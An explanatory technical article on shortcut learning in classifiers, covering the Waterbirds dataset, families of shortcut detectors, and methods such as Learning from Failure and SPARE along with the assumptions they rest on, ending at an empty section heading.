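# What shortcut detectors assume: easy-to-learn shortcuts, revealing explanations and available counterfactuals

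## Shortcuts and the three kinds of detector

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs into classes from examples labelled with the right answers. Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, but doesn't dictate how it reaches them. If an incidental feature accompanies the right answer often enough, a model can score well by relying on that feature, which researchers call taking a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A shortcut detector is a method for finding such reliance, preferably without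 knowing beforehand what to look for.

Most of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from one artificial dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, form the class "waterbird", and all other species form the class "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other one. The task is to name the class, and the intended basis for doing so is the bird.

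The bird's own appearance is therefore the core feature, the one the model is meant to use. The background is irrelevant to the task as intended, so its correlation with the label is spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes a spurious correlation from a shortcut. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. The feature the model then relies on, here the background, is the shortcut feature. The survey also distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. Some hold in the world at large, as waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

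Class and background together divide the training set into four groups. *ExMap* (2024), which presents a method for mitigating shortcuts without group labels, lists the number of images in each:

| Bird | Background | Training images | Share of its class | Background points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 95% | the right label |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 5% | the wrong label |
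| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 5% | the wrong label |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 95% | the right label |

The 240 images in the two middle rows are the shortcut-conflicting samples, meaning training examples in which the shortcut feature points to the wrong label. A group label is an annotation that places an image in one of the four rows. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) writes it as a pair, such as (waterbird, water background). Anyone who has group labels can quickly notice a shortcut by counting the errors in each row. Detectors are needed because group labels are often expensive outside purpose-built datasets, and people can't annotate a feature that nobody has thought of.

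### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the shortcut

The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on examples held back from training. These are ordinarily chosen at random, so they have the same correlations as the rest of the data. A classifier that uses only the background, labeling an image "waterbird" whenever it contains water, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and would do about as well on a test set with the same proportions. A second classifier that uses only the bird and mislabels one in twenty, whatever the background, would also be 95% accurate. The two have the same overall accuracy, although the first gets every shortcut-conflicting image wrong.

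The two classifiers do differ in worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. It is 0% for the first and 95% for the second. Sagawa and colleagues could measure it well because they had made the backgrounds themselves and could split each class in the test set evenly between land and water. For average accuracy, they weighted the groups by their training proportions to match what an ordinary test would give. A standard network trained to convergence reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. If that group was the smallest, waterbirds on land, its 40% error rate lowered the average by less than half a percentage point, because the group carries about 1% of the weight. When training was stopped after a few passes over the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

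Geirhos and colleagues made the same point with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once they broke the link between position and shape. A rule based on shape, one based on position and one based on the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) would all have done well on the first set of new images.

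This also happens in real datasets without anyone arranging it. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a language model to spot fake news in an Urdu corpus where the fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35. On a held-back fifth of that corpus, the model had an F1 score of 0.929 (F1 measures classification quality from 0 to 1). Haroon then trained it on the whole corpus and applied it to a second one, where both classes average roughly 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, though half of the 13,388 were real. The two corpora also differ in topic, so the experiment does not isolate length as the cause. Still, a model that relied on length would label nearly all of these longer articles fake.

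### What counts as irrelevant

So far we have assumed that the background is irrelevant. Steinmann and colleagues point out that someone might instead want to classify birds by habitat, which would make the background the core feature and the plumage the spurious one. Every pixel and label could stay the same while the purpose changed, so no statistic computed from the images can show which purpose is intended.

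Researchers use "spurious" in several senses. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and coded how each explained what makes a correlation spurious. The most common reason was that the correlation would fail on new data (44% of the papers), followed by its irrelevance to the task (36%). Others appealed to social harm or to what a human would use, and some papers gave more than one reason. Only 4% relied on the statistical meaning, a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what developers expect of a model and is rarely a property of the data.

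Even if we settle on the causal meaning, inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify which features are shortcuts. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two yes-or-no features, say the shape and colour of a handwritten digit, and data pooled from two sources of equal size.

In the first version of the story, shape determines the label and colour is the spurious feature. The label matches shape 75% of the time. Colour then follows the label, matching it in 80% of cases in one source and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. In the second version, colour determines the label and shape is spurious. The label matches colour 85% of the time, and shape follows the label, matching it in 80% of cases in one source and 70% in the other, or 75% overall. The pooled data are nevertheless the same in both versions. Both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of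 examples, only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

Lin and colleagues prove that the ambiguity in the example is general. For any such distribution of inputs and labels, some other process would generate the same distribution with a different set of causal features. In the example, knowing which source each item came from resolves the ambiguity, because the spurious feature's agreement with the label varies between sources while the causal feature's does not. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) still starts from the result that no method can identify shortcuts in general without side information. Inspecting a trained model may reveal which features it uses, but not whether it should use them. A detector therefore needs something from outside the data, either a person's judgment or an assumption about what shortcuts are like.

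### Families of detector

Steinmann and colleagues sort detectors into four families according to how they work, and name a typical assumption for three of them.

Utility-based detectors measure how fast or how well a model learns different examples. They use an ordinary labelled training set, with no group labels. Some train a deliberately weak network, or one whose training objective favours whatever is easy to fit. Others track an ordinary network during its first passes over the data. They then divide the examples into those the model learns easily and those it does not. On Waterbirds, the second set should consist largely of the 240 shortcut-conflicting samples, which a later training run can weight more heavily. This division does not identify the shortcut, so someone still has to look through the examples to find out that it is the background. According to the survey, these methods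 assume that shortcut features are easier to learn than core features (the ease assumption), and they often also need some examples without the shortcut. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, the training set would contain no shortcut-conflicting examples for these methods to find.

Explanation-based detectors start from a trained model. They apply an explanation technique to its decisions, often one that produces an attribution map, a heatmap scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output. If the map for a photo of a gull highlights the waves rather than the gull, a person can suspect that the model relies on the background. Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one at a time, so several methods group similar maps and show a person the groups, while others break explanations down into recognisable concepts. The result is a candidate feature, and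 a domain expert usually decides whether the model should be using it. Radiologists made that judgement in the DeGrave study of COVID-19 X-rays, which the survey places in this family. These detectors assume that a shortcut the model uses will be visible in an explanation of the model (the explanation assumption).

Causality-based detectors estimate what causes what, which requires more than a table of inputs and labels. One method in the survey uses data from interventions, in which someone sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it. Another compares several environments, such as different hospitals, and a third requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Some methods estimate how much a feature affects the label, and others test for a hidden common cause. According to the survey, this family may assume that counterfactual or interventional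 data are available (the counterfactual assumption). A counterfactual is the version of a particular example that would have existed had one attribute been different and everything not caused by it stayed the same, such as this gull, in this pose, in front of a bamboo forest. Anyone with the cut-out birds can make one for Waterbirds in seconds, but it is much less clear how to make the version of a chest X-ray that would have come from a different hospital.

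The fourth family, perturbation-based detection, changes the inputs and measures how far performance drops. For instance, it may remove a band of frequencies from an image. It generally relies on someone who knows the field to choose what to perturb.

Steinmann and colleagues complain that "these assumptions are rarely made explicit", which makes it difficult to judge what a given method can and cannot do. They ask authors to state the assumptions more clearly and to evaluate existing methods in more diverse scenarios that test them. They write that utility-based approaches "often" assume ease of learning and that causality-based ones "may" assume the data exist, so they do not claim that every method in a family makes the same assumption. Waterbirds seems to meet all three assumptions. The background fills its own region of the picture, where a heatmap can show it, and anyone can swap it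 by cutting and pasting. It also seems quick to learn, since Sagawa's briefly trained network failed almost completely on its worst group, though the shortage of waterbirds in the training set may have contributed. A detector's success under these conditions does not show how well it would work without them.

### Missed shortcuts and false alarms

A detector can miss a shortcut by failing to report a spurious correlation that the model relies on, or raise a false alarm by reporting a shortcut that the model does not have. A miss leaves people trusting a model they shouldn't. A false alarm may lead them to "repair" a sound model, perhaps by training it away from a core feature. Neither error rate means much alone, since a detector can avoid every miss by flagging everything, or every false alarm by flagging nothing.

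Measuring the two rates requires knowing whether a shortcut is present, so experimenters usually plant the shortcuts themselves. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports a detector that flagged none of the clean datasets and caught about 79% of those with a planted shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) introduces separate measures for explanation methods, covering shortcuts the user already suspects, shortcuts the user does not know about, and false alarms.

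Planting a correlation does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests five planted correlations between a target sound and a background sound, such as birdsong with wind. Four of them became shortcuts, meaning the classifiers recognised the target better when its usual background was present. The fifth, which paired dogs with clocks, showed no such effect. A detector that reported nothing about dogs and clocks would therefore be right, but scoring it against the planted correlations would count this as a miss.

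## Learning from Failure: finding shortcuts by what a model learns first

The classifiers that ignored the pairing of dogs with clocks had a usable correlation in their training data. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for such cases, which is that a correlation becomes a shortcut only when the irrelevant feature is easier to learn than the intended one. Its debiasing method, LfF, is probably the clearest example of a method that relies on this ease assumption.

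### Swapping the target and the shortcut feature

Every image in the first experiment of Learning from Failure has two attributes. Colored MNIST images show a handwritten digit in some colour. Corrupted CIFAR-10 images show an object, such as a ship or a horse, with a distortion, such as fog or pixelation. Each digit is paired with its own colour and each kind of object with its own distortion, and 99% of the training images follow these pairings.

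Nam and colleagues used images in which digit and colour were correlated to train one network to classify the digit and another to classify the colour. They tested both on images in which every combination of digit and colour was equally common, and compared them with networks trained on data without the correlation.

| Dataset | Attribute to name | Irrelevant attribute | Accuracy after correlated training data | Accuracy after uncorrelated training data |
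|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Distortion | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Distortion | 22.72% | 80.00% |

Digit and colour were equally correlated in both tasks, but the correlation roughly halved accuracy at predicting digits and barely changed accuracy at predicting colours. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on the correlated data lowers accuracy on the balanced test, and benign if it does not. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) also swaps the target and the correlated attribute. A network trained to identify an X-ray's data source showed almost no sign of using the patient's health condition.

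Both papers interpret the asymmetry as a difference in ease of learning. The swap measures only harm, so this interpretation would be circular if "easier" just meant "the attribute that did the harm". The last column of the table gives some independent support, since networks with no correlation to exploit also did better on colours than on digits, and much better on distortions than on objects.

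The malignant and benign cases also differed in the timing of learning. A network's loss on an example measures how badly its prediction fits the label. In the malignant cases, the loss on shortcut-aligned images (those where the shortcut feature points to the right label) quickly fell towards zero. The loss on shortcut-conflicting images rose at first, and fell only once the loss on aligned images was near zero. In the benign cases, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. This evidence comes from only a handful of attribute pairs, and later experiments varied ease of learning more systematically.

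### Two networks and a loss function

LfF trains two networks together on the same batches of images. The biased network is meant to learn the shortcut and as little else as possible. The debiased network is the one people would use, and its training gives more weight to the examples on which the biased network does poorly.

Write p for the probability that a network gives to the correct label. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The biased network uses generalized cross-entropy (GCE) instead:

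GCE = (1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, designed this loss for training data in which some labels are wrong. The loss, (1 − p^q)/q, approaches cross-entropy, −ln p, as q approaches 0, and equals 1 − p at q = 1. Its derivative with respect to p is −p^(q−1), which is the derivative of cross-entropy, −1/p, multiplied by p^q. Each example's effect on the network is therefore its effect under cross-entropy scaled by p^q, so examples that the network already gets right keep nearly all of their influence, while those it gets badly wrong lose most of theirs. Zhang and Sabuncu wanted this because the badly wrong examples are often mislabelled, and Nam and colleagues wanted it because, under a malignant bias, those examples are often shortcut-conflicting.

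The debiased network trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but LfF multiplies each example's loss by a relative-difficulty weight:

W = CE of the biased network / (CE of the biased network + CE of the debiased network).

The weight is 0.5 when both networks have the same loss on an example. It approaches 1 when only the biased network has a high loss, and 0 when only the debiased one does.

Some invented numbers for Waterbirds show how the parts work together. Suppose that early in training the biased network has started to rely on the background, and gives the label "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for a waterbird on water and 0.1 for a waterbird on land. The debiased network relies more on the bird and gives the label a probability of 0.7 in both cases. With two classes, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the network's score for the correct class has size 1 − p under cross-entropy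 and p^q × (1 − p) under GCE. Nam and colleagues took q = 0.7 from Zhang and Sabuncu.

| | Waterbird on water (aligned) | Waterbird on land (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|
| Biased network's p | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, −ln p | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| GCE, (1 − p^0.7)/0.7 | 0.102 | 1.144 |
| Scaling factor, p^0.7 | 0.929 | 0.200 |
| Pull under cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Pull under GCE | 0.093 | 0.180 |
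| Debiased network's p | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Debiased network's cross-entropy | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Relative-difficulty weight W | 0.23 | 0.87 |

Under GCE, the conflicting image still has more influence on training than the aligned one, but about twice as much instead of nine times as much. If all 1,057 waterbirds on water and all 56 on land behaved like these two, the aligned images together would have about twice the influence of the conflicting ones under cross-entropy and almost ten times under GCE. The biased network would keep learning to rely on the background, which would lower p for the conflicting images and reduce their influence further.

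In the debiased network, the waterbirds on land make up 5% of their class but receive 17% of the total weight. If the biased network becomes more confident, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, that share rises to 64%. LfF therefore depends heavily on how biased the biased network is. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with ordinary cross-entropy, LfF scored 49.90% on Colored MNIST, no better than a network without debiasing (50.34%). When they trained it with GCE, LfF scored 74.01%.

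LfF's other results were strong for 2020. With 99.5% of the training images aligned, it raised accuracy on the balanced test from 35.34% to 63.39% on Colored MNIST and from 17.93% to 31.66% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The paper also tests LfF on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. Accuracy on faces that went against this correlation rose from 52.52% to 81.24%, close to the 83.40% achieved by a method that used group labels. The gain was smaller for recognising heavy makeup, from 33.75% to 45.48%.

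### SPARE: clustering the early outputs

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) presents SPARE, a method that uses an ordinary network's outputs after its first passes over the data instead of training a deliberately biased network.

They justify this with a simplified model in which a two-layer network is trained on inputs that are each the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. They prove that in the first training steps each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily, at a rate that depends on its squared magnitude and how strongly it correlates with the class. For two equally large classes in which 95% of examples are aligned, the spurious feature's squared magnitude is multiplied by 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, and the core feature's by 1. The spurious feature's contribution therefore grows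 faster if its magnitude is large enough to offset its smaller factor.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026) derive a similar condition from a different model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Their network learns the spurious feature faster at first if that feature's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the core feature, where α is the aligned share of the data. At α = 0.95 the factor is again 0.9. At α = 0.75 it is only 0.5, so the spurious feature would have to be more than twice as strong as the core one. Whether a feature is easier to learn therefore depends on the dataset, and a network could learn the same background before the core feature in one collection of photographs and after it in another.

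Yang and colleagues also prove a result about a slightly later stage of training, when the important quantity is each feature's noise ratio, meaning its noise relative to its magnitude. On aligned examples, the core feature's contribution to the model's output is at most about √2 times the spurious feature's noise ratio divided by the core feature's. If the background's noise ratio were a tenth of the bird's, the bird would contribute at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1 or −1.

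SPARE first trains a network for a few epochs (passes over the training data), often just one or two. Within each class, it then clusters the examples by the network's outputs, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette analysis, which scores how well separated the clusters are. Finally, it trains again, sampling each example in inverse proportion to the size of its cluster. If the clusters matched the Waterbirds groups exactly, this second run would sample each waterbird on land about 19 times as often as each waterbird on water, so the two groups would appear equally often. When the clusters are less distinct, SPARE favours the small ones even more.

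SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.0% for LfF and 62.6% for ordinary training. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned images, SPARE reached 83.0% and LfF 0.0%. That 0.0% is not directly comparable with the 63.39% LfF reached on its own version of Colored MNIST, which was an average over a balanced test, with ten classes and a different network. But LfF's average accuracy on the five-class version was only 25.0%, barely above the 20.1% for ordinary training, so its success on its own version did not extend to a fairly similar dataset.

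### From "learned early" to "spurious"

LfF gives low weight to images on which the biased network soon has a small loss, and SPARE gives low weight to images in large clusters of early outputs. Neither checks whether the feature learned early is irrelevant to the task. To conclude that it is spurious, we have to make four assumptions, each of which can fail separately. The shortcut feature must be easier to learn than the relevant one, and the data must contain some samples that conflict with the shortcut. The hard examples must be hard because of the shortcut, not because they are mislabeled or rare, and the network must not yet have fitted every training example.

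If the irrelevant feature is not easier to learn, LfF has little signal for finding it. The two loss curves in the benign cases nearly coincided, so the weights would not separate aligned from conflicting images and would be highest for images that were hard for other reasons. Missing a benign bias does no damage because, by definition, such a bias does not lower accuracy. The dangerous case is a shortcut that the network relies on but does not learn first, because the biased network would then pick up some of the core feature and LfF would steer the debiased network away from that feature.

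SPARE behaves differently. In Yang and colleagues' theoretical model, every member of a class has the same core feature, so only the spurious feature and noise make outputs differ within a class. Real waterbirds vary, and the theory treats that variation as noise. If there is enough of it, the clusters will follow differences between birds instead of backgrounds. SPARE will still return at least two clusters, because silhouette analysis compares each cluster with its neighbours.

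Something like this may have happened on Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of animal photographs in nine broad classes with no known shortcuts. SPARE split every class into two clusters. In each class, the network classified 99% or 100% of the first cluster correctly, and between 9% and 64% of the second. Yang and colleagues examined the clusters with the most errors, noticed that the network mistook many frogs for insects, and used attribution maps to trace this to green leaves. This is a real discovery, but it concerns only two of the nine classes. For the other seven, the clusters show that the network learned some images before others, but finding out why would take further investigation.

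Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, replace the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn with the assumption that group proportions differ between the training set and a second dataset. Their method looks for a feature whose correlation with the label is high in the training set and changes in the second dataset. It found at least 60% of the minority-group examples in each of their four benchmarks, and more than 80% in three of them.

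### Too few conflicting samples, or too many

Without any shortcut-conflicting samples, LfF would still give some images higher weights than others, but all of them would be shortcut-aligned. SPARE would still divide each class, but on some other basis. Nam and colleagues say they assume such samples exist, yet LfF also improved accuracy on a dataset they built with none in the training set. The training images showed six actions only in their typical settings, such as climbing on a rock wall or diving underwater, while the test images showed the same actions in other places. LfF raised accuracy from 51.85% to 62.98%, perhaps by giving more weight to pictures in which the setting was less prominent. Better accuracy after debiasing therefore does not prove that a method found the conflicting samples.

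Conflicting samples also cause trouble when they exist, because the biased network trains on them too. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared LfF's biased network with one trained on explicit labels for the shortcut feature. Only 1% of the data were conflicting samples, but LfF's network still learned something from them. It did better on the balanced test than a fully biased network should, and the gap between the weights for conflicting and aligned images shrank. The paper's fix is to train several networks briefly, then discard the images that most of them flag as conflicting before training the biased network.

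Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, go further and train the biased network only on synthetic images. These come from an image generator trained on the dataset, which they expect to reproduce mostly the typical pairings. Both remedies make the biased network more reliable at detecting whatever is easy to learn, but they still assume that this is the shortcut.

### Hard for some other reason

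Mislabelled examples are the clearest case of difficulty unrelated to a shortcut. Suppose an annotator labelled a waterbird on water "landbird" by mistake. With the numbers used above, the biased network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1, as it does for a genuinely conflicting image. The debiased network gives it 0.3, so the weight is 0.66. That is below the 0.87 of a conflicting image but nearly three times the weight of a correctly labelled aligned one. If annotators had mislabelled one in twenty of the 4,555 aligned Waterbirds images, there would be about 228 errors, almost as many as the 240 conflicting samples. SPARE would have the same problem, since the mislabelled waterbird would probably join the cluster of landbirds on water.

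*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) tested this by adding wrong labels to Colored MNIST. LfF did worse than ordinary training even when the share of wrong labels was small. The weights of mislabelled aligned images overlapped with those of correctly labelled conflicting images, so LfF emphasised both. Cleaning the labels first did not help, because the cleaning methods also pick out hard examples and so removed many of the conflicting images.

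Ahn and Yun's own method scores images by entropy, which measures how uncertain the biased network's prediction is and ignores the recorded label. With 1% conflicting samples and 10% wrong labels, it reached 91.81% on Colored MNIST, against 39.24% for ordinary training. But it works only if the biased network's predictions on conflicting images are uncertain rather than confidently wrong. In the Waterbirds example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same entropy, so the score would not separate the two images.

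Rarity has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues examined two rivals to SPARE on CelebA. One of them, Just Train Twice, treats an image as conflicting if a briefly trained network misclassifies it. The groups these two methods produced followed hair colour, which is the class itself, more closely than gender, the shortcut feature. Blond hair is the rarer class, so a network misclassifies many of its images early in training. SPARE's groups followed gender more closely, which is some evidence that clustering within each class avoids this confusion.

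Backgrounds can also affect how difficult an image appears to be. Fazla and Hashemi found that a standard difficulty score for Waterbirds images changed significantly when they removed the background. A common-looking bird can score as harder than an unusual one because of its background alone. They therefore train one network on the easy features and a second on what the first leaves unexplained, and score each image separately on both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, raise the same concern about detectors that use errors, losses or gradients. Their method uses several differently trained networks to suggest ways to split each class in two. It keeps an outlier only if removing the difference between the two parts moves the outlier back towards its own class.

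### After the network has fitted everything

All of these signals fade with further training. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out in *Out of Spuriousity* that a network with zero training loss has no hard cases left. If both of LfF's networks gave 0.99 to every correct label, every image would have a weight of one half. SPARE's clusters would also merge, because all the outputs in a class would be close to the same value. Yet the final network might have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set and still fail on new ones.

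The useful period can be short because, according to Ciranni and colleagues, biased networks tend to memorise conflicting samples within very few epochs. GCE slows this down, and in Nam and colleagues' experiment on Colored MNIST the biased network stayed close to random guessing on conflicting images. SPARE relies on stopping in time. On the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues chose the epoch by checking the clusters against a validation set with group labels, so they already knew the shortcut. For Restricted ImageNet, which had no such labels, they clustered the outputs after two, four, six and eight epochs and inspected the results by eye.

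## When the shortcut is not easier to learn

Nam and colleagues did not adjust how hard each attribute was to learn. Other researchers have built datasets in which they can gradually vary how hard a shortcut is to learn. Their experiments show how much easier the shortcut must be than the intended attribute before a network learns it first, and what happens to detectors when the difference is too small.

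### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two meanings of "easy to learn". A feature's predictivity is how often it gives the right training label on its own. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A background that fills most of a photograph is highly available, even if it often points to the wrong label.

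To vary the two independently, they generate artificial data from a pair of hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. If an example's label y is +1 or −1, each number comes from a bell curve with mean yμ and standard deviation 1, so its sign usually matches the label. A larger μ means higher predictivity: the sign is right 85% of the time if μ is 1.04 and 90% of the time if μ is 1.28. The network sees only a list of 100 numbers:

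x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are fixed random directions, and a_s and a_c are amplification factors. Doubling a_s doubles the shortcut's contribution to the input but adds no information about the label, so an ideal classifier would undo the scaling. Hermann and colleagues can also make a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network, so that the classifier has to undo that transformation to recover the feature.

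After training, they test the classifier on a grid of 900 points that covers all combinations of z_s and z_c. The classifier's reliance score is how closely its decisions follow the sign of z_s minus how closely they follow the sign of z_c. Some reliance on the shortcut is justified because the shortcut carries information in this data, so they subtract the reliance score of the statistically optimal classifier and call the difference the shortcut bias. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and their other settings, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

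When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for instance when its predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times the core feature's. The bias grew with the depth of the network and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. In images, a much smaller ratio was enough. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and set each shape's availability by its size. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, was biased towards the less predictive shape when that shape was four times as available as the other.

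They also analyse very wide two-layer networks mathematically and find that linear networks have no bias towards available features. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the shortcut needs only about 24% more amplification for the network to be more sensitive to it. The proof uses several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the result shows the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

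Availability matters in photographs too. Using images from Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the birds or removed patches or colour from the background. Framing the birds more tightly could therefore make the background harder to learn without changing its correlation with the label.

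### How strong the correlation has to be

Fazla and Hashemi's condition for learning the shortcut first is β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. The factor 2α − 1 is the net push towards using the shortcut, α − (1 − α), because aligned examples push the network towards it and conflicting examples push the network away.

Suppose the shortcut's strength β_s is 1 and the core feature's strength β_c is 0.8. The condition then holds at α = 0.95 and fails at α = 0.85, although neither feature has changed. The last two columns below show how fast an example's margin (how strongly the output favours its correct label) would grow at the start of training if the two features' contributions add up on aligned examples and oppose each other on conflicting ones.

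| Aligned share α | Shortcut, β_s(2α − 1) | Core, β_c | Margin growth, aligned | Margin growth, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Fazla and Hashemi prove that when the condition holds, the expected margin is positive on every aligned example and negative on every conflicting one for an initial period of training. The corresponding loss is below log 2 (about 0.69, the loss of a 50/50 guess) on the aligned examples and above it on the conflicting ones.

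At α = 0.85 the network would also start to classify the conflicting examples correctly, so a method such as Just Train Twice, which looks for misclassified examples, would find few. But margins on the aligned examples would still grow fifteen times as fast as those on the conflicting ones. A method that ranks examples by their loss might therefore separate the two, provided the birds don't vary too much in difficulty. The ease assumption can fail in the strict sense without making every utility-based detector fail.

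Nobody can yet use the inequality to check a real dataset, because Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave the two strengths undefined. But for Waterbirds images of landbirds on land, they observed more directly that a network's output for the background alone settled much sooner than its output for the bird alone.

*Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto, 2022) shows how the effect of a single colour bias depends on how strongly colour is correlated with the digit. In its dataset, Biased-MNIST, each digit has a default background colour, and an image receives that colour with a chosen probability. The test images have random colours, so guessing from colour alone gives 10% accuracy. The table lists the accuracy after ordinary training and the approximate number of conflicting images among MNIST's 60,000 training images.

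| Images with the default colour | Conflicting images | Accuracy on random colours |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 600 | 89.1% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 72.1% |
| 99.7% | 180 | 33.4% |
| 99.9% | 60 | 10.4% |

In Nam and colleagues' terms, the same bias goes from nearly benign to fully malignant. Barbano and colleagues conclude that a bias is malignant only if it is easier to learn than the target and correlates strongly enough with it. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations for the drop, because raising the correlation also removes nine-tenths of the images from which the network could learn to ignore colour.

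Colour was also detectable early in training when it did limited damage later. Barbano and colleagues cluster the network's internal representations of the images and use the clusters as substitute colour labels for a debiasing method. At a correlation of 99.5%, debiasing reached 92.9% accuracy with clusters taken after 10 epochs, but only 74.4% with clusters taken after 80. The network apparently organised the images more by colour at first and more by digit later. A detector applied early in training can therefore pick up a feature that the finished model relies on much less.

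### A simple shortcut and a complicated target

The case for assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn is clearest when the shortcut and the intended feature differ in kind. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies inputs made up of +1s and −1s, where the label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the exclusive-or function, XOR). Neither entry alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. A third entry agrees with the label on most examples, and the network can use it just by giving it a large weight. The remaining entries are noise.

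Earlier theory usually simplified the network or the training procedure. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a two-layer ReLU network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. At first the shortcut and the XOR signal grow by similar percentages per step, but the shortcut also receives a constant push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of entries (about ten times larger for 100 entries). The shortcut soon dominates, and the network becomes confident on the aligned examples. Those examples then produce almost no error to learn from, and the XOR signal nearly stops growing.

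By the time the network has seen enough data to learn XOR on its own, it is right on almost all aligned examples and wrong on almost all conflicting ones. The full result requires a correlation so extreme that the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as d grows. The analysis of the early phase, when the network learns the shortcut faster than XOR, works for any fixed conflicting share below one half.

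The network can eventually learn XOR if the share of conflicting examples stays large enough. In simulations with 100 entries, the shortcut's weight rose and then partly fell back, and several neurons picked up the XOR signal around step 500. LaBonte and Muthukumar also show that in an idealised network with one neuron, the signal grows at a rate of 2c(1 − c) ln((1 − c)/c), where c is the conflicting share. That rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do, so the signal would grow less than a quarter as fast in the more strongly correlated data.

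### Making the shortcut almost as complicated

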